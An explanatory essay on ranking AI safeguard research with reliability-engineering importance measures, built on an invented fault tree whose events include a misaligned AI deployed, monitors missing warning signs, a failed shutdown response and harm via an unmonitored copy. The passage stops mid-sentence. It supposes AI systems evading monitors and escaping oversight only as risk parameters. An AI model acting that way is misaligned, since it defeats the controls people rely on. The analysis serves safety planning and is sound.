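# Slopes and finite changes in ranking AI safeguard research

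## How a risk model represents AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is any measure people rely on to keep an AI system from doing serious harm. Some safeguards work on the system itself, mainly through training. Others are there in case training fails, such as monitors that track what the system does and a response team that can shut it down. No safeguard works every time, so developers combine several and rely on one to work when another fails. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work.

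A risk model is a formula or diagram that computes the probability of a bad outcome from the probabilities of simpler events. When the bad outcome is an AI catastrophe, many of the simpler events are failures of safeguards, such as training that did not work or monitors that missed something. Many risk assessments don't use such a formula. Anthropic, for example, described the risk that misaligned actions by its Claude Opus 4 model would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". That may be all the evidence supports, but a research funder can't calculate anything from it. A funder with a formula can ask which line of safeguard research would reduce the probability of catastrophe the most. Reliability engineers have long ranked the parts of a system in a similar way, using several methods that do not always give the same answer.

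### Fault trees and cut sets

The fault tree is the classic diagram for this purpose. Engineers introduced it in 1961 to look for faults in a missile launch control system, according to Jahanian (2025) in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*. Its first large-scale application was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of US nuclear plants, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

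An analyst building a fault tree starts with the bad outcome, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes, using gates to join them. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. The analyst keeps breaking events down until, in their judgement, there is no point in going further. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advises stopping at component failures for which someone can obtain data. The events at the bottom are called basic events, and each gets a probability, written p.

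One of their examples is a very small fault tree for a reactor's water supply. Water reaches the reactor through two pumps, either of which is enough, and then through a single valve. The top event is that no water arrives. This happens if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail, so the tree has an OR gate at the top, with the valve as one input and an AND gate over the two pumps as the other.

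A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. The valve and pump 1 failing together would also stop the water, but that combination is not minimal, since the valve failing alone is enough. The cut sets are obvious from a sketch for the pumps but not for a large tree, where software finds them by replacing each gate with its inputs, from the top down, and discarding every combination that contains a smaller one.

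A fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst finds most credible, as Vesely and colleagues acknowledge. This is a bigger worry for AI than for plumbing because an AI system can find failure paths that nobody charted, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. People have still drawn fault trees of AI catastrophe, at least since Barrett and Baum (2016) mapped one without numbers in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Other kinds of diagram exist, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which kind suits which AI risk. The fault tree has the advantage of simple arithmetic.

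### A small invented example

The example in this section is a risk model with four basic events. Its numbers are invented and round to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates.

| Symbol | Basic event | Probability | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | A developer deploys an AI system with dangerous aims | 0.20 | Training methods |
| d | Monitors miss the warning signs | 0.50 | Detection |
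| r | The attempt to halt the harm then fails | 0.40 | Incident response |
| s | Harm takes a route that neither safeguard covers | 0.05 | Closing uncovered routes |

The event behind m is misalignment, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines as an AI system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviating from what humans intended. An AI system can also malfunction when its goals are as intended, but the example excludes such cases, so its top event is a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Research on training methods would lower m. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and training steers the system towards the ones they prefer.

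The next two events are linked because the example assumes that the operators stop the system in time if the monitors catch the warning signs. If the monitors miss them, the harm is already under way when people notice, and the outcome depends on a late attempt to halt it. Detection research, which lowers d, might include better interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside a neural network. Research on incident response lowers r. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) place interpretability tools among the barriers that help prevent a loss of control, and response plans drawn up in advance among those that limit the damage afterwards.

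The remaining term, s, covers harm that might come through a copy of the system running on computers that nobody monitors, in which case neither the monitors nor the response team would matter. Leaving this event out because it is vague would set its probability to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same rule to a larger calculation, where existential outcomes that do not pass through a specified catastrophe must stay in the sum unless the analyst explicitly assumes that they cannot happen.

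The probability of the top event, written R, now follows in four steps.

1. Harm gets past monitoring and response only if both fail. That is an AND gate, and for independent events the probabilities multiply: dr = 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.
2. So the two safeguards between them hold with probability 1 − dr = 0.80, and the uncovered route stays closed with probability 1 − s = 0.95.
3. Harm gets through if either of these gives way, which is an OR gate. The easiest way to compute it is to find the chance that neither gives way, 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and subtract from one. That leaves 0.24.
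4. None of this matters unless a developer has deployed a system with dangerous aims in the first place. That is another AND gate, so the 0.24 gets multiplied by m.

Put together:

R = m[1 − (1 − dr)(1 − s)] = 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048

The tree has two minimal cut sets, {m, d, r} and {m, s}. In the first, a dangerous system is out, the monitors miss it and the response fails, which has probability 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04. In the second, a dangerous system is out and finds an uncovered route, which has probability 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, double-counts the cases in which all four events happen. Those cases have probability 0.002, so the true figure is 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.048.

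Nuclear engineers often skip that correction. When component failures have probabilities of one in ten thousand or less, the overlap between cut sets is negligible, so Vesely and colleagues just add the cut sets' probabilities. This shortcut is less safe with probabilities like 0.5 and 0.4. Here it overstates R by about 4 per cent, which is tolerable, but the error grows as the cut sets become more likely, and the exact formula takes no extra work.

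### Why the risk is a straight line in each probability

The formula expands to R = mdr + ms − mdrs. No term contains the same probability more than once, so R changes linearly with any one of the four probabilities when the other three are fixed. A function with this property is multilinear.

When a system's components are independent, its risk changes in a straight line with each component's probability of failure. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (Hellmich, 2016) derives this by treating separately the cases where one component works and where it fails. Here, that component is the monitors, which miss the signs with probability d. R is 0.086 if they certainly miss the signs and 0.01 if they certainly catch them, since only the uncovered route is then left. The actual risk is the average of those two figures, weighted by d and 1 − d. Neither figure depends on d, so R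 changes in a straight line as d changes. At d = 0.50, R is halfway between them, at 0.048.

The risk formula can also be understood geometrically. Each of the four events either happens or does not, which makes sixteen combinations, and the top event occurs in five of them. The combinations can be represented as the corners of a four-dimensional cube, with a 1 at those five corners and a 0 at the rest. The risk formula interpolates linearly between the corners, so mathematicians call it the multilinear extension of the yes-or-no rule. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) explains this connection.

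Cutting d from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers R by 0.0076, and so does cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1. Reducing one variable while the others stay fixed has no diminishing returns per point of probability. But R is linear only in one variable at a time. Halving either d or r alone lowers R from 0.048 to 0.029. Halving both would lower R to 0.010 if the two reductions added, but it lowers R only to 0.0195, because a better response team has less to do once the monitors miss less.

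All of this assumes that the basic events are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the others. This assumption can greatly affect the result. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, so ten safeguards give no more protection than one.

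In the small example, dependence is mainly a concern between d and r. By the multiplication rule, the product dr is correct without assuming independence, as long as r is the chance that the response fails given that the monitors have missed the signs. It would be a mistake to test the response team separately, find that it fails 40 per cent of the time, and use 0.40 for r without asking whether the cases the monitors miss are also harder for the team. In the worst case, every response failure occurs in a case the monitors miss. The response then fails in those cases with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, and R is 0.086 instead of 0.048.

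Little is known about how often real AI safeguards fail together. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, and call the assumption "rarely justified". They explain that it is tempting because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has forty-five. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many failure modes are common to several of them. All seven are training and design methods, which the example would group under m. Their finding is therefore a reason to doubt that combining many training methods would make m tiny, but it is much weaker evidence about whether monitors and response teams fail together. The example keeps the independence assumption because without it, four numbers would not be enough to determine R.

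### What lies beneath a basic event

Engineers usually calculate a basic event's probability from other quantities rather than looking it up. For example, they work out the probability that a valve is broken when needed from how often such valves break and how often someone tests them. For a valve whose faults stay hidden until the next test and whose repairs are quick, Vesely and colleagues approximate this probability as half the failure rate times the interval between tests. In Jahanian's worked example, a valve that fails 1.5 times per million hours and is tested once a year is unavailable about 0.66 per cent of the time. Testing it every six months would roughly halve that figure without any improvement to the valve.

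The probabilities in the AI example are layered in the same way. The chance that monitors miss the warning signs presumably depends on how much of the system's activity they see, how well they recognise a bad sign and how soon anyone reads the alert. Detection research changes these deeper parameters, which in turn changes d.

The distinction matters for ranking because R is linear in d but may not be linear in the parameters that determine d. Jahanian's system has two identical valves, and one of its cut sets requires both to fail. Halving the failure probability of one valve halves the probability of that cut set. Improving the design of both valves so that each fails half as often reduces it to a quarter. The cut set's probability is nonlinear in the design parameter because that parameter changes the probabilities of two basic events at once.

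Similarly, an interpretability tool built for monitoring might also help a developer spot dangerous aims before deployment, which would lower m as well as d. The example assumes instead that each research direction changes its own probability but not the other three.

An analyst can use R to rank the four research directions in three ways. Ranking by slope compares how fast R falls for a small decrease in each probability from its present value. Ranking by extremes compares what R would become if each event were impossible or certain. Ranking by expected change compares R before and after the improvement that the research might deliver, such as a fall in d from 0.5 to 0.2.

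## Ranking by slope: Birnbaum importance and the differential importance measure

Ranking by slope is the oldest of the three approaches. The mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed it in 1969. *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2011) describes his work as the first on how much a single component contributes to a system's reliability. Birnbaum importance, written B, is the partial derivative of R with respect to one basic event's probability, which is the rate at which R changes when that probability changes and all the others stay fixed.

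R is a straight line in each probability, so an analyst can calculate its slope, the rise divided by the run, over the whole range from 0, where the event is impossible, to 1, where it is certain. That range has length 1, so B is R with the event certain minus R with the event impossible. For the monitors in the AI example, B is 0.086 − 0.010 = 0.076. The other three slopes are calculated the same way.

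| Basic event | Formula for the slope | R if certain | R if impossible | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (dangerous system deployed) | 1 − (1 − dr)(1 − s) | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| s (uncovered route) | m(1 − dr) | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| r (response fails) | md(1 − s) | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| d (monitors miss the signs) | mr(1 − s) | 0.086 | 0.010 | 0.076 |

So training methods rank first and detection last. Lowering m by one percentage point reduces R by 0.0024, about three times as much as lowering d by one point.

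Response ranks above detection, even though the monitors are the less reliable safeguard, because each safeguard's slope contains the other's failure probability. A better response team helps only in the half of cases that the monitors miss, and better monitors help only in the 40 per cent of cases where the response would have failed. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, works out the general rule for a pair of components. B is higher for the more reliable one when either is enough to keep the system running, and higher for the less reliable one when the system needs both.

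### The probability of being critical

B is also the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the rest of the system is in a state where the top event occurs if the component fails and doesn't occur if it works. In the AI example, the monitors are critical when a dangerous system is out, the response would fail and the uncovered route stays closed. The probability of that is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.076, which equals the slope.

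The two numbers agree for a reason that takes three steps.

1. The slope is the difference between R with the event certain and R with the event impossible.
2. Now fix what happens to all the other basic events. Adding this one either tips the system into the top event or makes no difference, so the difference is 1 if the component is critical and 0 if it isn't.
3. The slope is the average of those ones and zeros over everything the other events might do. The average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1.

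The second step assumes that an extra failure never helps. Reliability engineers call a system with this property coherent. A system might not be coherent if, for example, a power cut disables the monitors but also stops the AI system they are watching. The slope for the power cut could then be negative, and a negative slope can't be a probability, as Borgonovo (2022) points out in *Reliability Importance Measures*.

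The third step needs independence, because the other events must behave in the same way whether or not this one happens. Rausand warns that the derivative is unusable as a definition when components share a common cause of failure. In the worst case for dependence in the AI example, the response fails in 80 per cent of the cases the monitors miss and never in the others. The monitors are still critical with probability 0.076, since the response still fails 40 per cent of the time overall. But if the 80 per cent stays fixed as d changes, the slope for d is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.152, which is twice as high. This moves detection from last place to second, above closing uncovered routes, whose slope falls to 0.12. The lower places in such a ranking are therefore hard to trust.

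An analyst who has a fault tree but no probabilities can still calculate a crude version of B, called structural importance, by setting every probability to one half. *A measure of the importance of roads based on topography and traffic intensity* (Szajowski and Wlodarczyk, 2021) applies this measure, among others, to the streets of a Polish town. The analyst only has to count the combinations of the other events in which each event is critical. In the AI example, the other three events can combine in eight ways, and m is critical in five of them, s in three, and d and r in one each. This is the same order as before, except that d and r are tied, so the slope ranking in this example comes mostly from the shape of the tree rather than the invented numbers.

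### How far the slope can be trusted

When the probability of a single basic event changes, B times that change gives the exact change in R, however large, because R is linear in each probability. For example, if detection research cuts d from 0.5 to 0.2, multiplying B by the change gives a fall in R of 0.3 × 0.076 = 0.0228. Putting d = 0.2 into the full formula gives R = 0.0252, which is also 0.0228 below the original 0.048. Borgonovo and Smith prove that this holds for every input of a multilinear risk model. *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) classes importance measures as local sensitivity indicators, because a derivative usually describes only what happens very close to one point, but that label understates the range over which B is accurate for a single basic event.

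The error arises when several probabilities change together. If d and r are both halved, adding the benefits their slopes predict overstates the total benefit by a third. If each falls by only 1 per cent of its present value, the sum is too high by only about half a per cent. B is therefore a local measure when several probabilities change together. It is also local for an underlying parameter whose effect on R follows a curve, because the slope of the curve changes as the parameter does.

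A success in one direction also changes the slopes in the others. Hellmich notes that B for a component doesn't depend on that component's own probability, but that the order of the components generally depends on all the components' probabilities. If d falls to 0.2, its own slope stays at 0.076. The slope for m drops from 0.240 to 0.126, because a dangerous system is now less likely to get past the safeguards, and the slope for r drops from 0.095 to 0.038. The slope for s rises to 0.184, which moves closing uncovered routes to first place, a change that a funder who ranked the four directions only once would miss.

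### Equal steps and the differential importance measure

A slope gives the benefit per percentage point, but not how many points a research programme will deliver. Anyone who funds the direction with the highest B therefore implicitly assumes that every direction would move its probability by the same number of points. This is implausible in the AI example, because detection research could conceivably take ten points off d, while s is only 0.05 and so can fall by at most five.

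The differential importance measure brings this assumption into the open. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001) introduced it in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* because decision makers needed to judge proposed changes that affect several basic events at once. The analyst has to state how far each probability moves. If Δᵢ is the very small move in the probability of event i, then

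DIMᵢ = BᵢΔᵢ ÷ (B₁Δ₁ + B₂Δ₂ + … + BₙΔₙ)

The numerator is the change in risk due to event i, and the denominator is the change due to all the events together. Each event gets a share of the total, and the shares add up to one. Only the relative sizes of the moves matter, since doubling all of them leaves every share unchanged.

Analysts usually choose between two rules for how the probabilities change. Under equal absolute changes, every probability changes by the same number of percentage points, so the Δs cancel and the shares are proportional to B. Under equal proportional changes, every probability changes by the same percentage of its current value, so the shares are proportional to B × p.

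| Basic event | B | Share, equal absolute changes | B × p | Share, equal proportional changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.240 | 0.42 | 0.048 | 0.36 |
| s | 0.160 | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| r | 0.095 | 0.17 | 0.038 | 0.29 |
| d | 0.076 | 0.13 | 0.038 | 0.29 |

Closing uncovered routes falls from second place to last. Its slope is steep, but a tenth of s is only half a percentage point, whereas a tenth of d is five points. Detection and response now tie. The formula contains d and r only as the product dr, so cutting either one by a given percentage has the same effect.

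Dividing B × p by R gives what engineers call criticality importance and economists would call an elasticity. It is 0.79 for d, so a 1 per cent cut in d lowers R by 0.79 per cent. It gives the same ranking as the rule of equal proportional changes.

Borgonovo (2006) compares the two rules in a larger example, using twenty basic events from a nuclear plant model of more than a thousand. Switching from equal proportional changes to equal absolute changes moves the first-ranked event to seventh and the fifteenth-ranked event to first. A correlation that gives extra weight to the top of each list is −0.32, so the two rankings tend to run in opposite directions. Borgonovo had to make up the events' probabilities because the original study didn't print them. The example is therefore good evidence that the choice of rule can overturn a ranking, but it can't show how often this happens in practice.

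Neither rule fits research well, because there is no reason to expect a year's work to take the same number of points, or the same percentage, off m as off d. The definition also allows any other set of moves. Suppose an analyst thinks that detection research would shift d by four points for every point that each of the other directions shifts its own parameter. The shares are then 0.38 for d, 0.30 for m, 0.20 for s and 0.12 for r, and detection moves from last to first although the slopes are unchanged. A funder who knows how far a small grant would shift each parameter can use those amounts as the moves, which also brings cost into the ranking.

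### Adding up the shares of a group

Research programmes often cover more than one basic event. A programme on the operation of deployed systems might improve both the monitors and the response team, and a funder would want to compare it with one on training methods. B can't be used for this comparison, because a partial derivative describes a change in one variable and doesn't extend naturally to a group of variables.

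The sum of several slopes can exceed 1, so it can't always be read as the probability that the group is critical. Borgonovo gives the example of a component with three rare failure modes, any one of which brings the system down. The usual approximation for rare events gives each mode a slope of 1, so two of them together would have an importance of 2.

The differential importance measure avoids this because its shares of a small total change can be added together. Under equal absolute changes, d and r have a combined share of 0.30, so the joint programme ranks below training methods, which have 0.42. It ranks well above them under equal proportional changes, with 0.58 against 0.36. The funder can work this out without running the risk model again. But adding shares is valid only for very small changes. Larger changes, such as halving d and r, involve an interaction that the shares leave out.

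### When slopes have different units

All four inputs in the AI example are probabilities. Many risk models also contain rates, such as how many times a year something goes wrong, and then the slopes may not be comparable.

Borgonovo and Smith illustrate this with a model of one hazard and one barrier. The hazard arises 0.1 times a year, and the barrier fails to stop it with probability 0.1. The risk is the product of the two, 0.01 accidents a year. The slope with respect to the hazard's frequency is the barrier's failure probability, 0.1, which is a pure number. The slope with respect to the barrier's failure probability is the hazard's frequency, 0.1 per year. Because the slopes have different units, their equal values don't mean that the hazard and the barrier matter equally. If time were measured in months, the hazard's slope would still be 0.1 but the barrier's would be about 0.008,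 and the hazard would seem to matter twelve times as much even though the system was the same.

The rule of equal absolute changes fails for the same reason, since 0.01 per year can't be equated with a probability of 0.01. Equal proportional changes still work, because a 1 per cent cut in either input lowers the risk by 1 per cent, so each has a share of one half whatever the unit of time. The general definition also works if the analyst states each move in its own units, because multiplying each slope by its move then gives an amount of risk.

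The same trouble would arise in the AI example if an analyst replaced m with the number of dangerous systems that developers deploy each year. It also arises within a single component. *Which parameters are important?* (Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena, 2018) considers components whose time to failure depends on two parameters, one with a unit of time and one with no unit. Each component has two slopes that can't be compared or added. Converting the slopes into shares of a small change in risk lets the analyst add each component's shares and rank the components.

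### The case for using slopes

Although much depends on the size of the moves, slopes have real advantages over direct estimates of the changes. The biggest is that B doesn't depend on the component's own failure probability. Suppose an optimist puts d at 0.2 and a pessimist puts it at 0.8. The optimist calculates a present risk of 0.025 and the pessimist 0.071, but if they accept the same values for m, r and s, they agree that each percentage point cut from d lowers the risk by 0.00076. This agreement is useful for AI safeguards, whose failure rates are often little more than guesses.

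Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, make a similar case from their work at Finland's nuclear regulator. They write the risk as R = aX + b, where X is a component's failure probability, a is its slope and b is the risk that doesn't involve the component. X describes the component's quality, and a describes how exposed the system would be without it. They recommend plotting each component by X and a. A component moves sideways on the plot when it becomes more reliable and down when it gains a backup. They find this plot easier to read than one based on two relative measures, including in a comparison of pump lines before and after upgrades.

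The independence from p is also the most common criticism of B, according to Borgonovo (2006). Two components can have the same slope even if one fails half the time and the other almost never does, and there is far more to gain from improving the first. This is a fair objection to ranking by B alone, but it has less force when B is combined with the change in p.

Slopes also take little computation. Once R is known, each slope takes one more run of the model, with that event set to impossible. For d, the slope is (0.048 − 0.010) ÷ 0.50 = 0.076. A model with a thousand events needs about a thousand runs, whereas checking every pair of events for interactions would take around half a million.

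Slopes can also guide data collection. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating B, and then spending most of the time improving the estimates for components with a high B. In the AI example, s is the vaguest of the four probabilities and has the second steepest slope. If s were 0.15 instead of 0.05, R would be 0.016 higher. An error of the same size in d would change R by less than half as much. So s is worth estimating more carefully, even if research could do little to reduce it.

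For a funder, the most useful property of slopes is that they can be compared before anyone has forecast how much research would change d or m. The slope for m is 3.2 times the slope for d, so detection research is the better choice if it would take more than 3.2 points off d for every point that training research would take off m. Once a forecast is available, multiplying it by the slope gives the change in risk.

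The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses slopes in much this way to monitor safety systems at nuclear plants, according to its training module *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)*. The plant's risk model supplies B once for each monitored part. Every quarter, the plant reports what fraction of the time that part was out of service over the previous three years. Subtracting an industry baseline and multiplying by B gives the approximate change in the yearly frequency of core damage. If B were 0.0001 per year and a pump were out of service 3 per cent of the time against a baseline of 1 per cent, the pump would add two in a million per year. The NRC adds up these contributions and similar ones for unreliability, then gives the system a colour, from green for a total below one in a million to red for a total above one in ten thousand.

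The NRC supplements the multiplication with a limit on the number of failures, because a part with a low B could otherwise deteriorate badly while its system stayed green. A system that reaches the limit loses its green rating whatever the calculated change in risk.

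## Ranking by perfect safeguards or certain failure: Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth

With slopes, the analyst must estimate how far research would move each probability. Ranking by extremes needs no such estimate, because the analyst sets a basic event's probability to 0, as if the safeguard were perfect, or to 1, as if it had stopped working. The analyst then recalculates R. In the AI example, perfect monitors would lower R from 0.048 to 0.010, and useless ones would raise it to 0.086.

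Risk reduction worth is the present R divided by R with the event impossible, which for the monitors is 0.048 ÷ 0.010 = 4.8. Risk achievement worth is R with the event certain divided by the present R, or 0.086 ÷ 0.048 = 1.8. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the NRC, defined both. It also expressed each as a difference, as *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) notes. As a difference, the monitors' risk reduction worth is 0.048 − 0.010 = 0.038, which is how much perfect monitors would lower R.

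Fractional contribution is the same difference divided by the present risk, 0.038 ÷ 0.048 = 0.79. Fussell-Vesely importance, named after the engineers J. B. Fussell and William Vesely, is the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. The two numbers are usually close, and many engineers use the names interchangeably.

Apart from the cut-set version, all of these are the slope in another form. R is a straight line in p, so taking p down to 0 lowers R by pB, and taking it up to 1 raises R by (1 − p)B. Dividing by R gives

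fractional contribution = pB ÷ R

risk achievement worth = 1 + (1 − p)B ÷ R

Because R is a straight-line function of p, removing all of p lowers R by exactly a hundred times as much as removing 1 per cent of it. Fractional contribution therefore equals criticality importance, the percentage fall in R from a 1 per cent cut in p. Risk reduction worth equals 1 ÷ (1 − fractional contribution), so it ranks events in the same order.

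| Basic event | p | Fractional contribution | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (dangerous system deployed) | 0.20 | 1.00 | infinite | 5.0 |
| d (monitors miss the signs) | 0.50 | 0.79 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| r (response fails) | 0.40 | 0.79 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| s (uncovered route) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Training methods come first on every measure, since the top event can't happen unless a developer deploys a dangerous system. The uncovered route is last by fractional contribution and second by risk achievement worth. Its probability is already so low that reducing it further would barely lower R, but R would quadruple if that probability rose to 1.

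The fractional contributions add up to 2.75, not 1, because a catastrophe that needs m, d and r counts in full towards all three. This means an analyst can't add them to score a group. Perfecting the monitors, the response team or both leaves R at 0.010, so the pair's fractional contribution is 0.79, not 1.58.

### Counting cut sets and removing events

Only one minimal cut set, {m, d, r}, contains d, and its probability is 0.04. Dividing that probability by R gives the monitors a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.83, slightly more than the 0.79 from removing d.

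The gap comes from the cases in which all four events happen, which have probability 0.002. In these, the monitors miss the signs and the response fails, but the harm also has an uncovered route. Fussell-Vesely importance counts these cases towards the monitors because every event in {m, d, r} has happened. Fractional contribution leaves them out because perfect monitors would not have prevented the harm.

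Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, argue that fractional contribution is the right measure for setting priorities. They work for the company that makes RiskSpectrum, a fault-tree analysis program. They point out that better software can't close the gap, because the double counting is part of the cut-set definition. Their example is a system of three components that fails when any two of them fail. If all three are down, the cut-set definition counts the case towards the first component, even though the other two would have brought the system down without it.

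The size of the gap depends on the failure probabilities. If each of the three components fails half the time, its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.75, but removing its failures would cut the risk by a fraction of only 0.50. If each fails one time in a hundred, the figures are 0.668 and 0.664. At such low probabilities, nuclear engineers could treat the two measures as interchangeable with little error, but an analyst of AI safeguards who puts failure probabilities near one half can't. The measures are equal when the analyst adds up the cut sets' probabilities without correcting for overlap, which gives the monitors 0.80 on both.

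RiskSpectrum's makers plan to relabel its output to clear up the confusion. Fractional contribution will appear as "FC/FV", and the old cut-set figure as "FVH", where H stands for "historical".

### What the extremes are good for

Fractional contribution gives an upper limit on the benefit of research on a single basic event, which can lower R by at most pB. Rausand recommends using risk reduction worth to bound the benefit of a proposed improvement.

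An analyst can sometimes compare two programmes while knowing almost nothing about one of them except its ceiling, the most it could lower R. Closing every uncovered route would lower R by 0.008, and detection research would do the same by cutting d from 0.50 to about 0.39. A funder who is confident that detection research can achieve that cut should therefore prefer it to an equally expensive programme on uncovered routes. The funder does not need to forecast how the second programme would go, because even complete success would lower R by no more than the detection research.

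That argument is only as reliable as the estimate of p. If s were 0.15, closing the uncovered routes would lower R by 0.024, and detection research would have to lower d to about 0.15 to match it. An error in s, the vaguest of the four probabilities, therefore distorts the ceiling but does not change the slope for s.

Vesely and colleagues proposed risk reduction worth for choosing improvements, and risk achievement worth for finding the features that matter most in maintenance and reliability assurance. If a developer had to give up either the monitors or the response team, losing the team would be worse, because R rises to 0.105 without the team and to 0.086 without the monitors. Perfecting either one, however, brings the same benefit.

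Some safeguard research is maintenance in this sense. If new AI systems could evade today's monitors, d would rise towards 1, and research that kept the monitors effective would prevent an increase in R of up to 0.038. An analyst who assumed that d would stay at 0.50 without the research would not count this benefit.

### Where research falls short of perfection

Most research makes a failure less likely without making it impossible. Rausand says that engineers can't make a component perfectly reliable, and suggests replacing the perfect component in the calculation with a state-of-the-art one. He calls the result the credible improvement potential.

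Ranking by removal gives the same order as the rule of equal proportional changes, because both rank by pB. This ranking therefore matches the real benefits only if every research direction cuts the probability of the failures it targets by the same fraction. The order of the real benefits can differ when one direction prevents most of the failures it targets and another prevents few.

Risk achievement worth is a much poorer guide to new research. It measures how much R would increase if the monitors were useless, and that increase is not a benefit that any improvement to them could deliver.

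Risk achievement worth also favours safeguards that already work well. Vrbanić and colleagues show that it can't exceed 1/p. The limit for the monitors is 2, because they already fail half the time and certain failure would at most double the risk. A safeguard that failed nine times in ten could never score above about 1.1, even if it had the most room for improvement and was cheap to improve. The uncovered route, with a probability of 0.05, could score as high as 20.

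Successful research can raise a safeguard's risk achievement worth. If detection research cuts d to 0.2, R falls to 0.0252. R with useless monitors is still 0.086, so their risk achievement worth rises from 1.8 to 3.4. Vrbanić and colleagues regard such a rise as a sign that the system relies too heavily on one part. They compare two ways of improving a system whose only safeguard fails one time in ten. Halving that safeguard's failure probability doubles its risk achievement worth from 10 to 20, while adding a backup that fails half the time leaves it at 10. The higher score is a reasonable warning about dependence on one safeguard, but both improvements halve the risk.

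### Cut-offs in nuclear regulation

US nuclear operators use Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth mainly to sort a plant's parts into those that matter a lot for safety and those that matter little, which requires choosing a cut-off. Parts that matter little can then qualify for less demanding testing and paperwork.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) quoted one set of cut-offs in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a letter to the NRC's chairman. A part was in the high category either if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if just one of the measures exceeded a higher cut-off, 0.1 for Fussell-Vesely importance or 100 for risk achievement worth. Other applications used other numbers, and the committee wrote that nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of core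 damage.

The federal rule on sorting, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, contained no numerical cut-offs as of July 2026. It leaves the decision to a panel of experts who must consider the plant's risk model. The numbers come from the trade body NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose guidance NEI 00-04 makes a part a candidate for the high category if it passes any one of three tests:

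- its Fussell-Vesely importances, summed over its ways of failing, exceed 0.005;
- its highest risk achievement worth for a failure of that part alone exceeds 2;
- its highest risk achievement worth for a failure shared with similar parts exceeds 20.

A Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005 is therefore enough alone, whereas the cut-offs in the committee's letter also required a risk achievement worth above 2. In NEI's worked example, a valve has a risk achievement worth of 1.7 when it fails alone. It still qualifies, because its Fussell-Vesely importances add up to 0.011 and its risk achievement worth is 54 when it fails together with two similar valves. NEI based its cut-offs largely on values accepted in earlier applications. They may work well in practice, but precedent alone doesn't show what amount of risk they correspond to. A part that meets none of the three cut-offs still goes through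 further calculations and the panel's review.

The rules may change, because the NRC is rewriting much of its reactor licensing regulation and was aiming to have a final version for its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, Power Magazine reported. A proposed method, discussed in the Electric Power Research Institute's *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288*, would also use absolute amounts of risk for parts that hold pressure, such as pipes. It would place such a part in the low category if the part contributed less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage.

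The nuclear cut-offs would not help in the AI example. All four events have a Fussell-Vesely importance many times the cut-off of 0.005, as expected in a risk model with four events instead of thousands. The cut-off of 2 for risk achievement worth would exclude the monitors and any safeguard that fails half the time, regardless of the rest of the system.

### The 1998 exchange

Before the committee wrote its letter, Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) had objected in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that the importance of a group of parts has no simple relationship to the importance of each part. Some common measures therefore do not realistically show how total risk responds when parameters change. The measures also usually ignore uncertainty about the parameters, so it is unclear how far to trust a ranking.

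In the AI example, useless monitors raise R by 0.038 and a useless response team raises it by 0.057, but if both are useless, R rises by 0.152, well over the sum of 0.095. Relaxing the standards for several low-ranked safeguards at once could add far more risk than you would expect from their separate scores. The advisory committee repeated this warning in 2000.

Vesely answered with some "supplemental viewpoints" in the same journal, and Cheok, Parry and Sherry replied in a single page, *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (1998). According to Laitonen and Niemelä, the exchange held that Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth have no direct relation to each other. They disagree, and give one:

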